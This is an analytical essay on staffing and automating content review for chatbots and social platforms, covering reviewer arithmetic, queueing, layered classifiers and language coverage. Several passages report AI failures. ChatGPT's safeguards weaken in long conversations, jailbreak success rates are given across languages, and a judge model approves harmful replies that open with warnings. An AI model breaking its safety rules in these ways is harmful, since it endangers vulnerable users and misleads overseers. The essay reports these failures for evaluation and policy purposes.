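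The number of requests is still small. OpenAI received 794 of the three kinds in the first half of 2026, or between four and five a day. This total leaves out American national security requests, which OpenAI is allowed to publish only as a broad range. Someone has to check that each request is valid, and many fail. In late 2025 OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of the 224 non-content requests, 62 of the 75 content requests and one of the ten emergency requests, in which an agency says that someone may die or suffer serious injury. Emergency requests now arrive about once a week and have to be handled at any hour.

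### From users to reviewers

Neither count covers suicide, which is probably the largest source of cases. To estimate that load, multiply the number of users by the share whose conversations are concerning, and multiply the result by the time it takes to review one case. Dividing by the hours a reviewer can work gives the size of the team:

reviewers = (users × rate × minutes per review) ÷ (60 × productive hours per reviewer)

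If each of the 126,597 child exploitation reports took a person ten minutes, the work would come to about 21,100 hours in half a year, or a little over 800 hours a week. A reviewer might manage 30 productive hours a week after breaks, training and meetings, so the job would need about 27 people.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) put this at 1.2 million people, based on 800 million users. At 1.2 billion users, the same rate would give 1.8 million people a week. Spending ten minutes on review for each person would take 300,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 10,000 reviewers.

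Only the 0.15% comes from OpenAI's data on these conversations, and that figure is uncertain. According to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*, the company cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect or measure and that its analysis was preliminary. Because these conversations are rare, wrongly flagging even one ordinary user in every 1,000 would account for two-thirds of the estimate. The method would also miss anyone who hid their intentions. The estimate is more than a year old, and OpenAI has changed its models since. The 1.2 billion is an upper limit for ChatGPT. The ten minutes and the 30 hours are illustrative assumptions.

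The table changes one or two of these inputs at a time.

| Change to the example | Cases a week | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 million | 10,000 |
| 900 million users | 1.35 million | 7,500 |
| 3 minutes per review | 1.8 million | 3,000 |
| 30 minutes per review | 1.8 million | 30,000 |
| Other mental health cases added | 4.4 million | about 25,000 |
| One case in 100 reaches a person | 18,000 | 100 |
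| One case in 100, at 30 minutes | 18,000 | 300 |

The "other mental health cases" are the 0.07% of users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and a further 0.15% who showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report both figures from OpenAI's analysis. The figure for suicidal planning is also 0.15%, so it is easy to confuse with the figure for emotional attachment. The row's figure of 25,000 is too high because some users surely fall into more than one group and are counted more than once.

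The average review may take longer than ten minutes. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer would need more than 66 hours to read everything that Brooks and ChatGPT wrote, which is over two weeks of the reviewer's productive time. Hardly any cases are that long, but if one in every 1,000 took 66 hours, the average would rise by four minutes. In practice a reviewer would have to search or summarise the longest conversations rather than read them in full. Some reviews should be quicker, because many of the 1.8 million people must be the same from one week to the next and their cases would already be familiar. But the formula counts only real cases, and false alarms could multiply the work several times.

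The share of cases that reaches a person matters more than any of these factors, changing the number of reviewers needed from 10,000 to 100. OpenAI's August 2025 post described human review only for threats to other people. For users at risk of suicide, OpenAI relied on the model, which it trained to withhold self-harm instructions, respond with empathy and direct the person to a crisis line. For privacy reasons, it did not refer these cases to the police. In April 2026, OpenAI described much the same approach, with ChatGPT offering local crisis resources and encouraging people to contact a professional or someone they trust.

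There is a good case for this. The chatbot can respond in seconds, while the person is asking for help. A reviewer who opens the conversation the next day may not know who the user is or where they live. People may also confide in ChatGPT because they think nobody is reading, and some would stop if they learned that a stranger would read every mention of suicide.

The automated response tends to fail when a person is most needed. OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules. The classifiers meant to block such answers sometimes underestimate how serious the content is. Even a correct response may achieve little, because a user can easily ignore a message with a phone number in it, as the technology newsletter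 Platformer points out. Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Platformer that a button to call a hotline or message an emergency contact might work better, and that the company needed to work much more with experts on the best approach.

A sensible compromise would be for human reviewers to read only the conversations in which the danger looks immediate or ChatGPT's own replies went wrong. Nobody outside OpenAI knows their share, but if it were one in 100, a team of 100 to 300 could read them. At an assumed $100,000 per reviewer a year, 300 reviewers would cost $30 million a year. The full 10,000 would cost $1 billion, or about 83 cents a year for each weekly user. That is a lot of money, but it is hard to argue that it makes the work impossible.

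Even a small team needs a minimum number of people, whatever the formula gives. A week has 168 hours, so covering one position around the clock takes between five and six people at 30 productive hours each. This minimum applies separately to each group of specialists whose work the others cannot do.

### Why waits grow before a team is full

The arithmetic so far assumes a team can spend every working hour on reviews. If it does, urgent cases may wait for hours because flags arrive unevenly.

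Under Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, the average number of open cases equals the rate at which cases arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays open. If 2,000 flags arrive a day and each stays open for three days, 6,000 flags will be open on average. The law holds as long as the team isn't falling steadily further behind, however irregularly the flags arrive and in whatever order the team takes them. Anyone who knows two of the numbers can calculate the third and use it to check a company's claims.

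The average wait can be misleading. A team that ranks its flags well could decide the urgent ones in ten minutes while the others wait a week. A company can also shorten the average by closing flags that nobody has read, as Facebook did in Myanmar.

Little's law helps explain why waits climb so steeply. In the simplest kind of queue, there is one reviewer, flags arrive at random, and reviews vary in length. If N cases are open on average, a new flag has to wait for those N cases and then takes one review itself, so it stays open for an average of N + 1 review-times. By Little's law, N equals the arrival rate multiplied by that time. The arrival rate multiplied by one review-time is the utilisation, u, so N = u(N + 1), which gives N = u ÷ (1 − u).

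| Utilisation | Average wait, in review-times | Average wait if a review takes ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 10 minutes |
| 80% | 4 | 40 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| 95% | 19 | 3 hours 10 minutes |
| 99% | 99 | 16 hours 30 minutes |

A reviewer who goes from being busy 80% of the time to 95% does 19% more work, but the wait for review becomes almost five times as long. Random arrivals come in bunches, and a reviewer can't save the idle time from a quiet spell for the next bunch. At 95%, the reviewer no longer has the slack they had at 80% to clear one bunch before the next arrives.

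Larger teams have much shorter waits at the same utilisation. If ten reviewers share a single queue at 95% utilisation, the average wait in the same model falls from 19 review-times to fewer than two, because a reviewer usually becomes free soon. With 100 reviewers, it falls to about a tenth of a review-time, or one minute. A tiny team therefore has fewer hours for review and also longer waits when it is equally busy. A large team loses some of its advantage if it divides its work into separate queues by language, country or type of harm.

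Flags arrive less regularly in practice than in the model. A dangerous challenge that spreads among teenagers, or a widely reported suicide, could send many similar conversations to reviewers on the same day. When reviewers are busy 80% of the time, their spare time keeps the wait short for urgent cases, though a manager may see it as a fifth of the wages wasted.

When flags arrive faster than the team can review them, neither ranking nor pooling can stop the backlog from growing. If 1,100 flags arrive each day and the team can handle 1,000, the backlog will reach 3,000 after a month, and a new flag will wait three days if the team takes them in order. If the company then hires enough people to handle 1,200 a day, the team will still need another month to clear the backlog.

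### The hiring lag

Suppose a team is at 80% utilisation, its load grows by 10% a month, and a new reviewer takes four months to hire and train. The load reaches capacity after about 2.3 months, the solution to 0.8 × 1.1^t = 1, where t is the number of months. Even if the company starts hiring today, the new reviewers will be ready more than a month and a half too late. By then the load will be 117% of the original capacity, with about four days' work in the backlog.

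Many companies would wait for clearer evidence that they needed more people. If this one starts hiring only when its team reaches capacity, the new reviewers begin work after 6.3 months. By then the load is 146% of the original capacity and the backlog is about 26 days' work, roughly six times what it would have been if hiring had started 2.3 months earlier.

The company can avoid this by deciding in advance what level of utilisation will trigger hiring. It should start hiring at 68% (1 ÷ 1.1^4) to have new staff in place just as the load reaches capacity. If it wants utilisation to be no higher than 80% when they arrive, so that urgent cases do not wait long, it should start hiring at 55%, even though a team at that level looks overstaffed to a finance department.

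Growth of 10% a month is close to ChatGPT's earlier rate. Until October 2025, its users doubled about every eight months, or grew by 9% a month. Since then, growth has been at most 50% a year, or about 3.4% a month. At that rate, a team at 80% of capacity has six and a half months before it is full, and the point at which it needs to start hiring rises from 68% of capacity to 87%. A company that starts in time can now hire fast enough to stay ahead, so ChatGPT's user growth is no longer much of an excuse for a team that cannot keep up.

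Workload does not always grow in line with user numbers, though, as the near-tripling of emergency data requests shows. It can also jump in a single day when a company starts looking for a new kind of harm. Suppose a team at 80% utilisation switches on a self-harm classifier that increases flags by 50%, which raises utilisation to 120%. Even with no other growth, the team will have a backlog of 24 days' work when the first new reviewers start four months later.

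The company can choose when this kind of jump happens, unlike a surge of new users, so it could wait to switch the classifier on until it has hired enough reviewers and they are ready. It could also shorten the lag by training a reserve of people who already have clearance to read chats, such as the contractors on Project Lily. But while the classifier is off, the company cannot see the users it would flag. If the company switched it on early and had the existing team open only the few flags that look most dangerous, it would have a long backlog but would reach some people sooner.

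## Letting AI do the first review

A company that cannot hire reviewers fast enough can have AI models do much of the reading. TikTok already removes most rule-breaking posts in the EU without a person looking at them, and Meta is giving much of its review work to language models. A chatbot company with a small review team has even more reason to try this. The main obstacle is that some of the most serious threats are so rare that even a very good classifier will be wrong about nearly everyone it flags.

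### Four layers of review

It makes sense to run the cheapest check first and leave human review for last. The first layer is the chatbot itself, which can refuse or redirect a request at almost no extra cost because it has to reply anyway. But it does little about users who disguise what they want, and a refusal doesn't alert anyone at the company.

Next, a small classifier scores every conversation. It has to be cheap to run at that volume, and small models are usually worse at telling a threat from a joke or a line of fiction.

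A reasoning model then reads the conversations that the classifier flagged, compares them with the company's rules, and either closes each case or passes it on. Suppose reading a week of one user's conversations costs ten cents. Doing this for all 1.2 billion users would cost $120 million a week, but doing it for one user in 1,000 would cost $120,000. The reasoning model can correct the classifier's false alarms, but it can't catch threats that the classifier missed.

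Human reviewers take the cases the model is unsure about and the most serious ones, such as those that might lead to a call to the police. Under the earlier assumptions ($100,000 a year and 30 productive hours a week), a ten-minute human review costs about $11, roughly 100 times as much as a review by the model. People also miss things, especially when nearly everything they open is harmless.

The delivery company DoorDash tried using language models for everything and found it too expensive. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes the company's switch to fast in-house models that filter out the obvious cases and a language model that scores the rest. The new system handles millions of messages a day, and safety incidents fell.

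TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), filed with California's attorney general, describes the company's layers of review. Software checks each upload's images, audio, title and description before it appears. If the software finds nothing, the video goes live. It removes the video if it detects a clear-cut violation, such as nudity, with high confidence, and sends everything in between to moderators. TikTok is also starting to use large language models, for example to extract factual claims from a video so that a moderator can check them. The company suggests that these models could be more precise, consistent and fast than human moderation, but gives no figures to support this.

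A harmful video that the software misses can still reach a moderator later, because users may report it or the system may send it for review once it has a lot of views. A chatbot conversation has no audience, so if the classifier passes it, probably no moderator will ever read it unless the company checks a random sample or runs a better classifier over old conversations.

### Why most flags are false alarms

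Suppose that in a given week one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users, or 12,000 people, poses a real threat to someone. A classifier with 90% recall flags 10,800 of them and misses 1,200. Even with a false positive rate of only 0.1%, it also flags about 1.2 million harmless users.

precision = 10,800 ÷ (10,800 + 1,199,988) = 0.9%

Reviewers would open 111 harmless cases for every real one. At ten minutes per case, reviewing the flags would take about 6,700 people working full-time. Each reviewer would come across a real threat about once every 19 hours of work, so real threats would be easy to miss.

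Precision is this low because the threat is rare, not because the classifier is faulty. OpenAI estimates that suicidal planning occurs among 0.15% of weekly users, 150 times the rate of threats in this example. With the same recall and false positive rate, the classifier would flag 1.62 million real cases and 1.2 million false ones, for a precision of 57%. If violent threats are rarer than one in 100,000, precision is even lower than in the example. OpenAI made about 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, or about 15 a week. If those were the only real threats, the classifier would flag 14 of them along with the same 1.2 million false alarms.

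The effect of a second model is easier to see in odds. Before any screening, the odds that a given user is a real threat are about 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false positive rate. Here that is 0.9 ÷ 0.001, or 900, which raises the odds to 0.009 to 1. Suppose the reasoning model then forwards 90% of the real cases it reads and 1% of the false alarms. That multiplies the odds by another 90, to 0.81 to 1, or 45% precision. Human reviewers would receive 9,720 real cases and about 12,000 false ones, and a team of 120 could read them all.

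The reasoning model also closes 1,080 real cases by mistake, so the two models together miss 2,280 of the 12,000, or 19%.

The 1% may be optimistic too. When a classifier flags a harmless conversation, it is often because the conversation looks like a threat, as a thriller writer's might, and a reasoning model could make the same mistake. If the reasoning model sent 10% of the false alarms on to the team, precision would be 7.5% and the team would need about 720 people. A company therefore has to test the reasoning model on conversations that the classifier has already flagged, because a test on ordinary conversations would greatly overstate its accuracy.

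### Raising the threshold

A company can also cut the load by raising the classifier's threshold. The table compares this with adding a second model, using invented rates. Whatever the real rates are, raising the threshold can never increase the number of real cases found.

| | Real threats passed to people | Real threats missed | False alarms | Precision | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
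| Low threshold (97% recall, 1% false positives) | 11,640 | 360 | 12 million | 0.1% | 66,700 |
| Threshold in the example (90%, 0.1%) | 10,800 | 1,200 | 1.2 million | 0.9% | 6,700 |
| High threshold (60%, 0.01%) | 7,200 | 4,800 | 120,000 | 5.7% | 710 |
| Very high threshold (30%, 0.001%) | 3,600 | 8,400 | 12,000 | 23% | 90 |
| Example threshold, then a model that passes on 10% of false alarms | 9,720 | 2,280 | 120,000 | 7.5% | 720 |
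| Example threshold, then a model that passes on 1% of false alarms | 9,720 | 2,280 | 12,000 | 45% | 120 |

With a little over 700 reviewers, the company could use the high threshold and miss 4,800 threats, or it could add a reasoning model and miss fewer than half as many, even with the weaker model. Adding the model costs more in computing, but at ten cents a case the bill is only about $121,000 a week.

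Raising the threshold is tempting because it shrinks the backlog, shortens waits and improves precision. All the metrics a manager sees get better, even though the company misses more threats.

The right threshold also depends on what happens after a flag. If the software deletes a post or bans a user by itself, the threshold should be high, because nobody will catch a mistake before it does harm. If a flag only sends the conversation to another model, a false alarm costs ten cents, and the threshold can be much lower. TikTok's system works roughly this way, removing content automatically when confidence is high and sending it to human reviewers when confidence is lower.

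### TikTok's smaller staff

A large platform has to screen uploads automatically. In the last quarter of 2025, TikTok removed 175 million videos worldwide, about 0.5% of all uploads according to IT-Online. That implies some 35 billion uploads. If a person spent 20 seconds on each, TikTok would need about 500,000 reviewers.

But until recently people still made many of the removal decisions. In the first half of 2024, 80% of removals of violating videos in the EU were automated, up from 62% a year earlier, according to *Digital Services Act* (2024), TikTok's summary of its report for that period. Social Media Today's *TikTok continues to add users in EU* (2026) puts the automated share of all removals at 94.1% by the first half of 2026. Over about the same period, TikTok's EU moderation staff fell by 41%, while the number of users rose by a quarter.

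| | EU users | Items removed | Removed automatically | EU moderators | Users per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 150 million | 22 million | 80% (videos only) | 6,354 | 24,000 |
| Second half of 2025 | 178 million | 112 million | 93.8% | 3,674 | 48,000 |
| First half of 2026 | 189 million | 104 million | 94.1% | 3,738 | 51,000 |

Even after the cuts, TikTok has about four times as many moderators per user in the EU as Facebook had in Myanmar at the end of 2018. The jump in removals is partly due to a change in counting, since Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* notes that the late-2025 total included comments for the first time.

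The automated share can rise without the human workload shrinking. If moderators handled the remaining 5.9% of removals in early 2026, they handled about 6 million, compared with perhaps 4 million two years earlier, when there were far more moderators. Many of the 6 million were presumably comments, which take less time to judge than videos. These totals also exclude everything that moderators reviewed and kept.

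The cuts alone do not break EU law. Virkkunen (2025), in *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, explained that the DSA sets no specific rules on the resources a platform must devote to moderation and allows automated decisions, as long as the platform enforces its rules diligently. Other large platforms also rely on software, as TikTok does. *Trading nuance for scale?*, a study of 439 million moderation decisions by eight very large platforms, found that the vast majority were automatic and applied in the same way across Europe.

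Speed is the clearest benefit of automation. TikTok's California filing states that over 96% of the content its software removed in 2024 came down before anyone had viewed it, which no team of people could do at this scale.

### What TikTok's accuracy figure leaves out

TikTok also says that 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. If software made 93.8% of 112 million removals and 2.4% of those were wrong, it wrongly removed about 2.5 million items in six months.

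The true number could be higher, depending on how TikTok confirms a decision. In an early report, TikTok (2023) counted an automated removal as an error only if the user appealed and TikTok restored the item, so wrongful removals that users didn't appeal were left out. TikTok may have changed its method since then. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) gave an accuracy of 99.2% for the first half of 2025. The later drop to 97.6% came in the same report that added comments, so it is hard to say whether the software got worse.

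Worldwide, TikTok reinstated 8.4 million of the 175 million videos it removed in the last quarter of 2025. That rate, 4.8%, is less flattering, but it includes videos removed by people and covers countries where the software may perform worse than in Europe.

Outside bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms disagree with TikTok much more often. In the second half of 2024 they rejected its decision in 17 cases and upheld it in 13, according to TikTok's own summary, while another 29 closed without a formal decision. Glismann (2026) reports in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* that one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, has found platforms' decisions wrong in more than 1,700 cases. Few users take a dispute that far, and those who do probably have stronger cases than most, so we cannot estimate the overall error rate from these results. They do suggest that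 contested cases are much harder than the average removal.

More seriously, all these figures leave out the harmful content the company missed, as Facebook's detection rate in Myanmar did. If 1,000 harmful videos go up and the software removes 100 videos, 98 of them harmful, its accuracy is 98%, but it has missed 902 harmful videos. In the threshold table, the classifier with the best precision also misses the most threats.

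### Meta's switch to language models

Meta adjusted its automated enforcement before it began replacing reviewers. In January 2025 it announced that it would allow more speech. It then used its automated systems more selectively, and mistakes became less common. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts incorrect removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted on Facebook and Instagram. But people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so there could still have been hundreds of millions of incorrect removals. About one in ten removals was wrong, according to The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*.

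Meta also took less action against hateful content and dangerous organisations. Social Media Today argues that less enforcement means more harm, but some of the missing removals would have been mistakes, so prevalence is a better test. Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of content. It rose for nudity and graphic violence on both platforms and for bullying on Facebook, but Meta attributed this largely to changes in how its reviewers were trained and worked, which affected how they labelled the sample. Measuring missed content therefore also depends on human judgement.

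In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that it would introduce more advanced AI enforcement over the next few years. The new tools use large language models, and Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that they will take over work from contractors such as Accenture, which had supplied Facebook's Burmese-speaking reviewers. Social Media Today quotes Meta's sensible condition for deploying the systems, that they "consistently perform better than our current methods".

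In May Meta announced 8,000 layoffs, including members of its integrity teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI was doing half of the company's content review by June. Although that headline refers to staff, The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), citing the Financial Times, describes a plan to give AI more than 90% of the review workload by the end of the year, and only for specific formats.

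In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that the result was "a mess". Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, summarises their accounts. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size, and one employee had tried to contact teams that no longer existed. The AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and wrongly took down posts. Users then found it harder than before to get those mistakes fixed.

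Meta replied that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people, on average, and found 10% more violations. The company advertised much larger gains in March. According to daily.dev's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*, the systems found twice as much sexual solicitation as human teams did in early tests, with an error rate more than 60% lower. The software may simply be better at detecting sexual solicitation than other violations.

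The employees and the company could both be right, because the overall error rate can fall while the error rate on hard cases rises. Suppose 90% of cases are easy and 10% are hard. People get 5% of the easy cases and 30% of the hard ones wrong, for an overall error rate of 7.5%. The AI gets 3% of the easy cases and 38% of the hard ones wrong, or 6.5% overall. The AI then makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but over a quarter more on the hard cases, where the staff say the problem lies. In its statement, Meta gave no breakdown that would settle this and didn't say who decided what counted as a mistake.

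The staff accounts also have weaknesses. People whose colleagues have lost their jobs to software are unlikely to be impartial about it, and they tend to hear more about its failures than its successes. But their complaint that teams have vanished does not depend on how accurate the AI is. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its removals at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026, so about one in 12 removals was still wrong, and somebody has to handle the appeals.

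### How well models judge conversations

These results come from social media, where most items are short. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026), from OpenAI, provides some evidence on chatbot conversations. Sheahan had reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations, look for places where the user's mood got worse, and judge whether ChatGPT had done something wrong to cause it. Conversations in which the user's mood got worse were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour.

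Sheahan then compared the models' judgements with labels from human experts. Each model rated the severity of a problem from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closest to the experts', followed by those of two older OpenAI models, o3 and then o1, the oldest of the three. The newer models were also better at finding real problems without raising false alarms, mainly because they missed fewer of the real problems. Sheahan concludes that o1, which was only about a year old at the time, was not capable enough for the job. OpenAI has released much stronger models since GPT-5, so a reasoning model in the third layer should be better now than this test suggests.

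The comparison has two limits that matter for staffing. It treats the experts' labels as correct, so it can measure how closely a model agrees with them but cannot show that the model is better. The test set also contained a larger share of bad behaviour than real traffic does. This is reasonable in research, because otherwise there would be almost nothing to find, but it makes false alarms look far less common than they would be in use. The classifier in the worked example would have a precision of 99.9% on a test set split evenly between threats and harmless conversations, but its precision on 1.2 billion real users is 0.9%.

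One of Sheahan's cases shows how the first screen could miss a scam. ChatGPT polished a user's messages begging someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The reasoning model detected the risk, but it reviewed the conversation only because the user's pleas for money sounded like real distress. Sheahan calls this a "fortunate catch". A scammer who wrote more calmly might have escaped review, however good the reasoning model was.

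### What still needs people

A company can expand screening and first reading by adding computing power. If it can afford to run a chatbot for another 400 million people, it can afford to run a classifier on their conversations, and probably a reasoning model on the flagged ones. Software can also summarise long transcripts for reviewers, and it spares people from seeing some disturbing material. TikTok's moderators removed 60% fewer videos for shocking and graphic content during 2024 as software took over more of that work.

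Human work still grows with the number of users, but from a much lower level. With the better reasoning model, the company in the example needs 120 reviewers for 1.2 billion users. If its users increased by 50% in a year, it would need 180. A company can hire and train 60 people in a year. Without the second model, it would have to hire more than 3,300. Layered review could therefore make it feasible to hire enough reviewers when it would otherwise be nearly impossible.

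Some of the remaining work is hard to hand over to AI because mistakes have serious consequences. Meta plans to keep people in charge of reports to law enforcement and appeals over accounts, according to EMARKETER's *Meta leans on AI to police content at scale*. Police referrals are few enough for people to read every one. Appeals are more numerous, but a user gains little from an appeal if the model that made the mistake also checks it.

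Companies also need people when a new kind of harm appears, such as the psychological distress that OpenAI was not looking for in early 2025. A reasoning model may flag something odd without a specific rule, as Sheahan's did, but a person still has to decide whether it matters and what the company should do.

Checking the software takes people too. In the worked example, the reasoning model closes about 1.19 million flags a week, and roughly one in 1,100 of them is a real threat. If reviewers reread 5,000 of the closed cases each week, they would find four or five. This would take about 28 people, almost a quarter as many as the main review team, and their jobs would be easy to cut because the backlog would look no different without them. Rereading closed cases would also miss the 1,200 threats that the classifier never flagged. A random sample of a million users would contain only about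 ten real threats, so people cannot find the unflagged ones by reading at random. The company would have to lower the classifier's threshold for a while, let the reasoning model sort through the extra flags, and have people read the most worrying ones.

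## Covering languages other than English

The staffing estimates so far treat reviewers as interchangeable, but a reviewer who reads only English cannot judge a threat in Tamil. A chatbot company could easily gain millions of users in a language while employing almost nobody who reads it, as Facebook did with Burmese.

### Where platforms put their reviewers

The best evidence on how companies divide reviewers among languages comes from reports the DSA requires them to publish. In *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*, Tonneau and colleagues (2025) collected the figures that YouTube, Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat and LinkedIn reported between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. They averaged each company's reports and assumed that an official EU language had no moderators if the company listed none for it.

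The number of moderators working in a language means little unless we know how much people post in it. Tonneau and colleagues estimated this from a dataset of 375 million tweets for X and a random sample of about 26,000 videos for YouTube. They used software to estimate the language of each item and corrected its estimates with labels from native speakers. They then divided the number of moderators for each language by the amount of content in it and compared the result with English.

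YouTube, Meta and TikTok had moderators for nearly every official EU language, while X, LinkedIn and Snapchat had large gaps. The Media Leader's *Social platforms' 'language blind spots' in content moderation bring brand safety concerns* reports that 16 million EU users of X (14%), 8 million of LinkedIn and 7 million of Snapchat had no moderator for their national language. Companies had sometimes translated their menus into languages such as Greek, Czech or Romanian without hiring dedicated moderators for them.

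Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, most of whose speakers live outside Europe, had fewer moderators than English for the same amount of content. On YouTube, such languages averaged 55% of the English level. On X, Portuguese had 9% of the English level, and Spanish and Arabic had 7% each. X had 27 moderators per million daily posts in English and about two per million in Spanish.

English is only a baseline for comparison here, and nobody outside X knows whether 27 is enough. Some languages may also have more harmful content than others, which would justify dividing moderators unevenly. On YouTube, most European languages had proportionally more moderators than English. But differences in need can hardly explain why X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, when its users posted 78 times as much in Italian.

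The table gives counts for ten languages. The counts for Meta, TikTok and YouTube come from INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, which uses reports from December 2024 to February 2025. The counts for X come from an older edition of X's *DSA Transparency Report* and are by moderators' primary language.

| | Meta | TikTok | YouTube | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 212 | 1,524 | 4,187 | 1,117 |
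| Spanish | 3,110 | 531 | 543 | 15 |
| Portuguese | 2,088 | 160 | 264 | 5 |
| French | 630 | 509 | 276 | 67 |
| German | 470 | 532 | 250 | 69 |
| Italian | 427 | 290 | 175 | 1 |
| Dutch | 154 | 99 | 53 | 0 |
| Polish | 112 | 146 | 230 | 0 |
| Danish | 39 | 15 | 19 | 0 |
| Latvian | 4 | 22 | 11 | 0 |

Meta's counts of Spanish- and Portuguese-language reviewers are high because the same people also cover Latin America. Its four Latvian-language reviewers are too few to keep one position staffed around the clock, which takes five or six people.

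X also lists moderators' secondary languages, which adds one Polish speaker and one Latvian speaker. Twelve of the EU's 24 official languages appear on neither list. One of them is Dutch, although more than 8 million people a month used X in the Netherlands.

Staffing alone does not explain how long X took to answer appeals against action on posts in each country. The median wait was 1.3 hours in Spain and more than two weeks in Italy, as its staffing would suggest. But the wait was nearly eight days in Germany, although X had 69 German-speaking moderators, and 1.3 hours in Romania, although it had no Romanian-speaking ones. The quick answers in Romania may only mean that whoever gave them relied on translation.

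X's moderation staff fell from 2,294 in November 2023 to 1,059, according to Social Media Today. In 2024, the European Commission asked X to explain its moderation cuts after its coverage shrank from 11 EU languages to seven, EUbusiness reported.

In February 2026 platforms published their first reports in a common EU format, which should have made such comparisons easier. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, audited eight of them. The format requires accuracy, precision and recall for automated moderation in each official language, but only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven. TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of its content, so it could not calculate its language coverage.

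The overall figures can also be misleading. Facebook reported an accuracy of 100% and a recall of 52%. Accuracy can round to 100% even if the software misses half the harmful posts, because it correctly ignores billions of harmless ones.

TikTok reported a recall of 93.8%, the same as the share of its EU removals made by software in that half-year. Trujillo and colleagues do not say how TikTok calculated its recall, but if the two figures measure the same thing, TikTok is counting only the violations it found. It could then report nearly 100% recall for a language without reviewers, because nobody would find the violations its software missed.

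### What chatbot companies disclose

Chatbot companies have told the public even less about languages. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that the company uses both automated tools and people, but not how many people or which languages they read. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that versions of Claude serve as classifiers, and it too gives no figures by language. The EU's general reporting rules do not require a breakdown of staff by language.

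The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter rules that follow, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). ChatGPT had reported 159 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). Newly designated services have six months to publish their first report covering moderators' languages, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, so OpenAI's should appear by the end of February 2027.

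That report will still leave out most of the world's languages. A College of Europe brief points out that the DSA's language duties are based on the official languages of EU countries. They do not cover Arabic, which about 1.1% of EU residents speak.

### How safeguards perform across languages

A network of government AI institutes ran the broadest official test of chatbot safeguards across languages. Singapore led the work, joined by institutes and government offices from eight other jurisdictions, including Japan, Kenya and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

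Of the 699 prompts in the full set, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, and violent and non-violent crime. Native speakers checked whether each reply was acceptable, meaning relevant and unlikely to help someone do harm. The report keeps the models anonymous. On average, 85.1% of Model A's replies and 73.7% of Model B's were acceptable, and every language came within about 10 to 15% of English.

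Some results were much weaker than the average. In each of Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models scored only about 50% on jailbreaks. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same kind of harm. Both models handled private information better in some other languages than in English. Small differences mean little, because a score based on 100 prompts can be off by ten points through chance alone, and Vij and colleagues ran the tests only once in most languages.

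They also had a third model judge the replies and compared its verdicts with those of the native speakers. The third model's task is close to that of the reasoning model that reads flagged conversations.

| | Judge model disagreed with people |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |

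Most often, the judge approved a reply that began with a warning but then gave harmful information. A company that used this model to check its safeguards in Japanese would have got nearly one verdict in five wrong, and the errors would often have made the safeguards look better than they were.

Results from other open models vary even more. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) measures how often harmful requests succeed against seven of them. In languages with little digital text, the average success rate ranged from 1.2% for the best model to 37% for the worst. The safety of people using these languages therefore depends heavily on which model the company chose.

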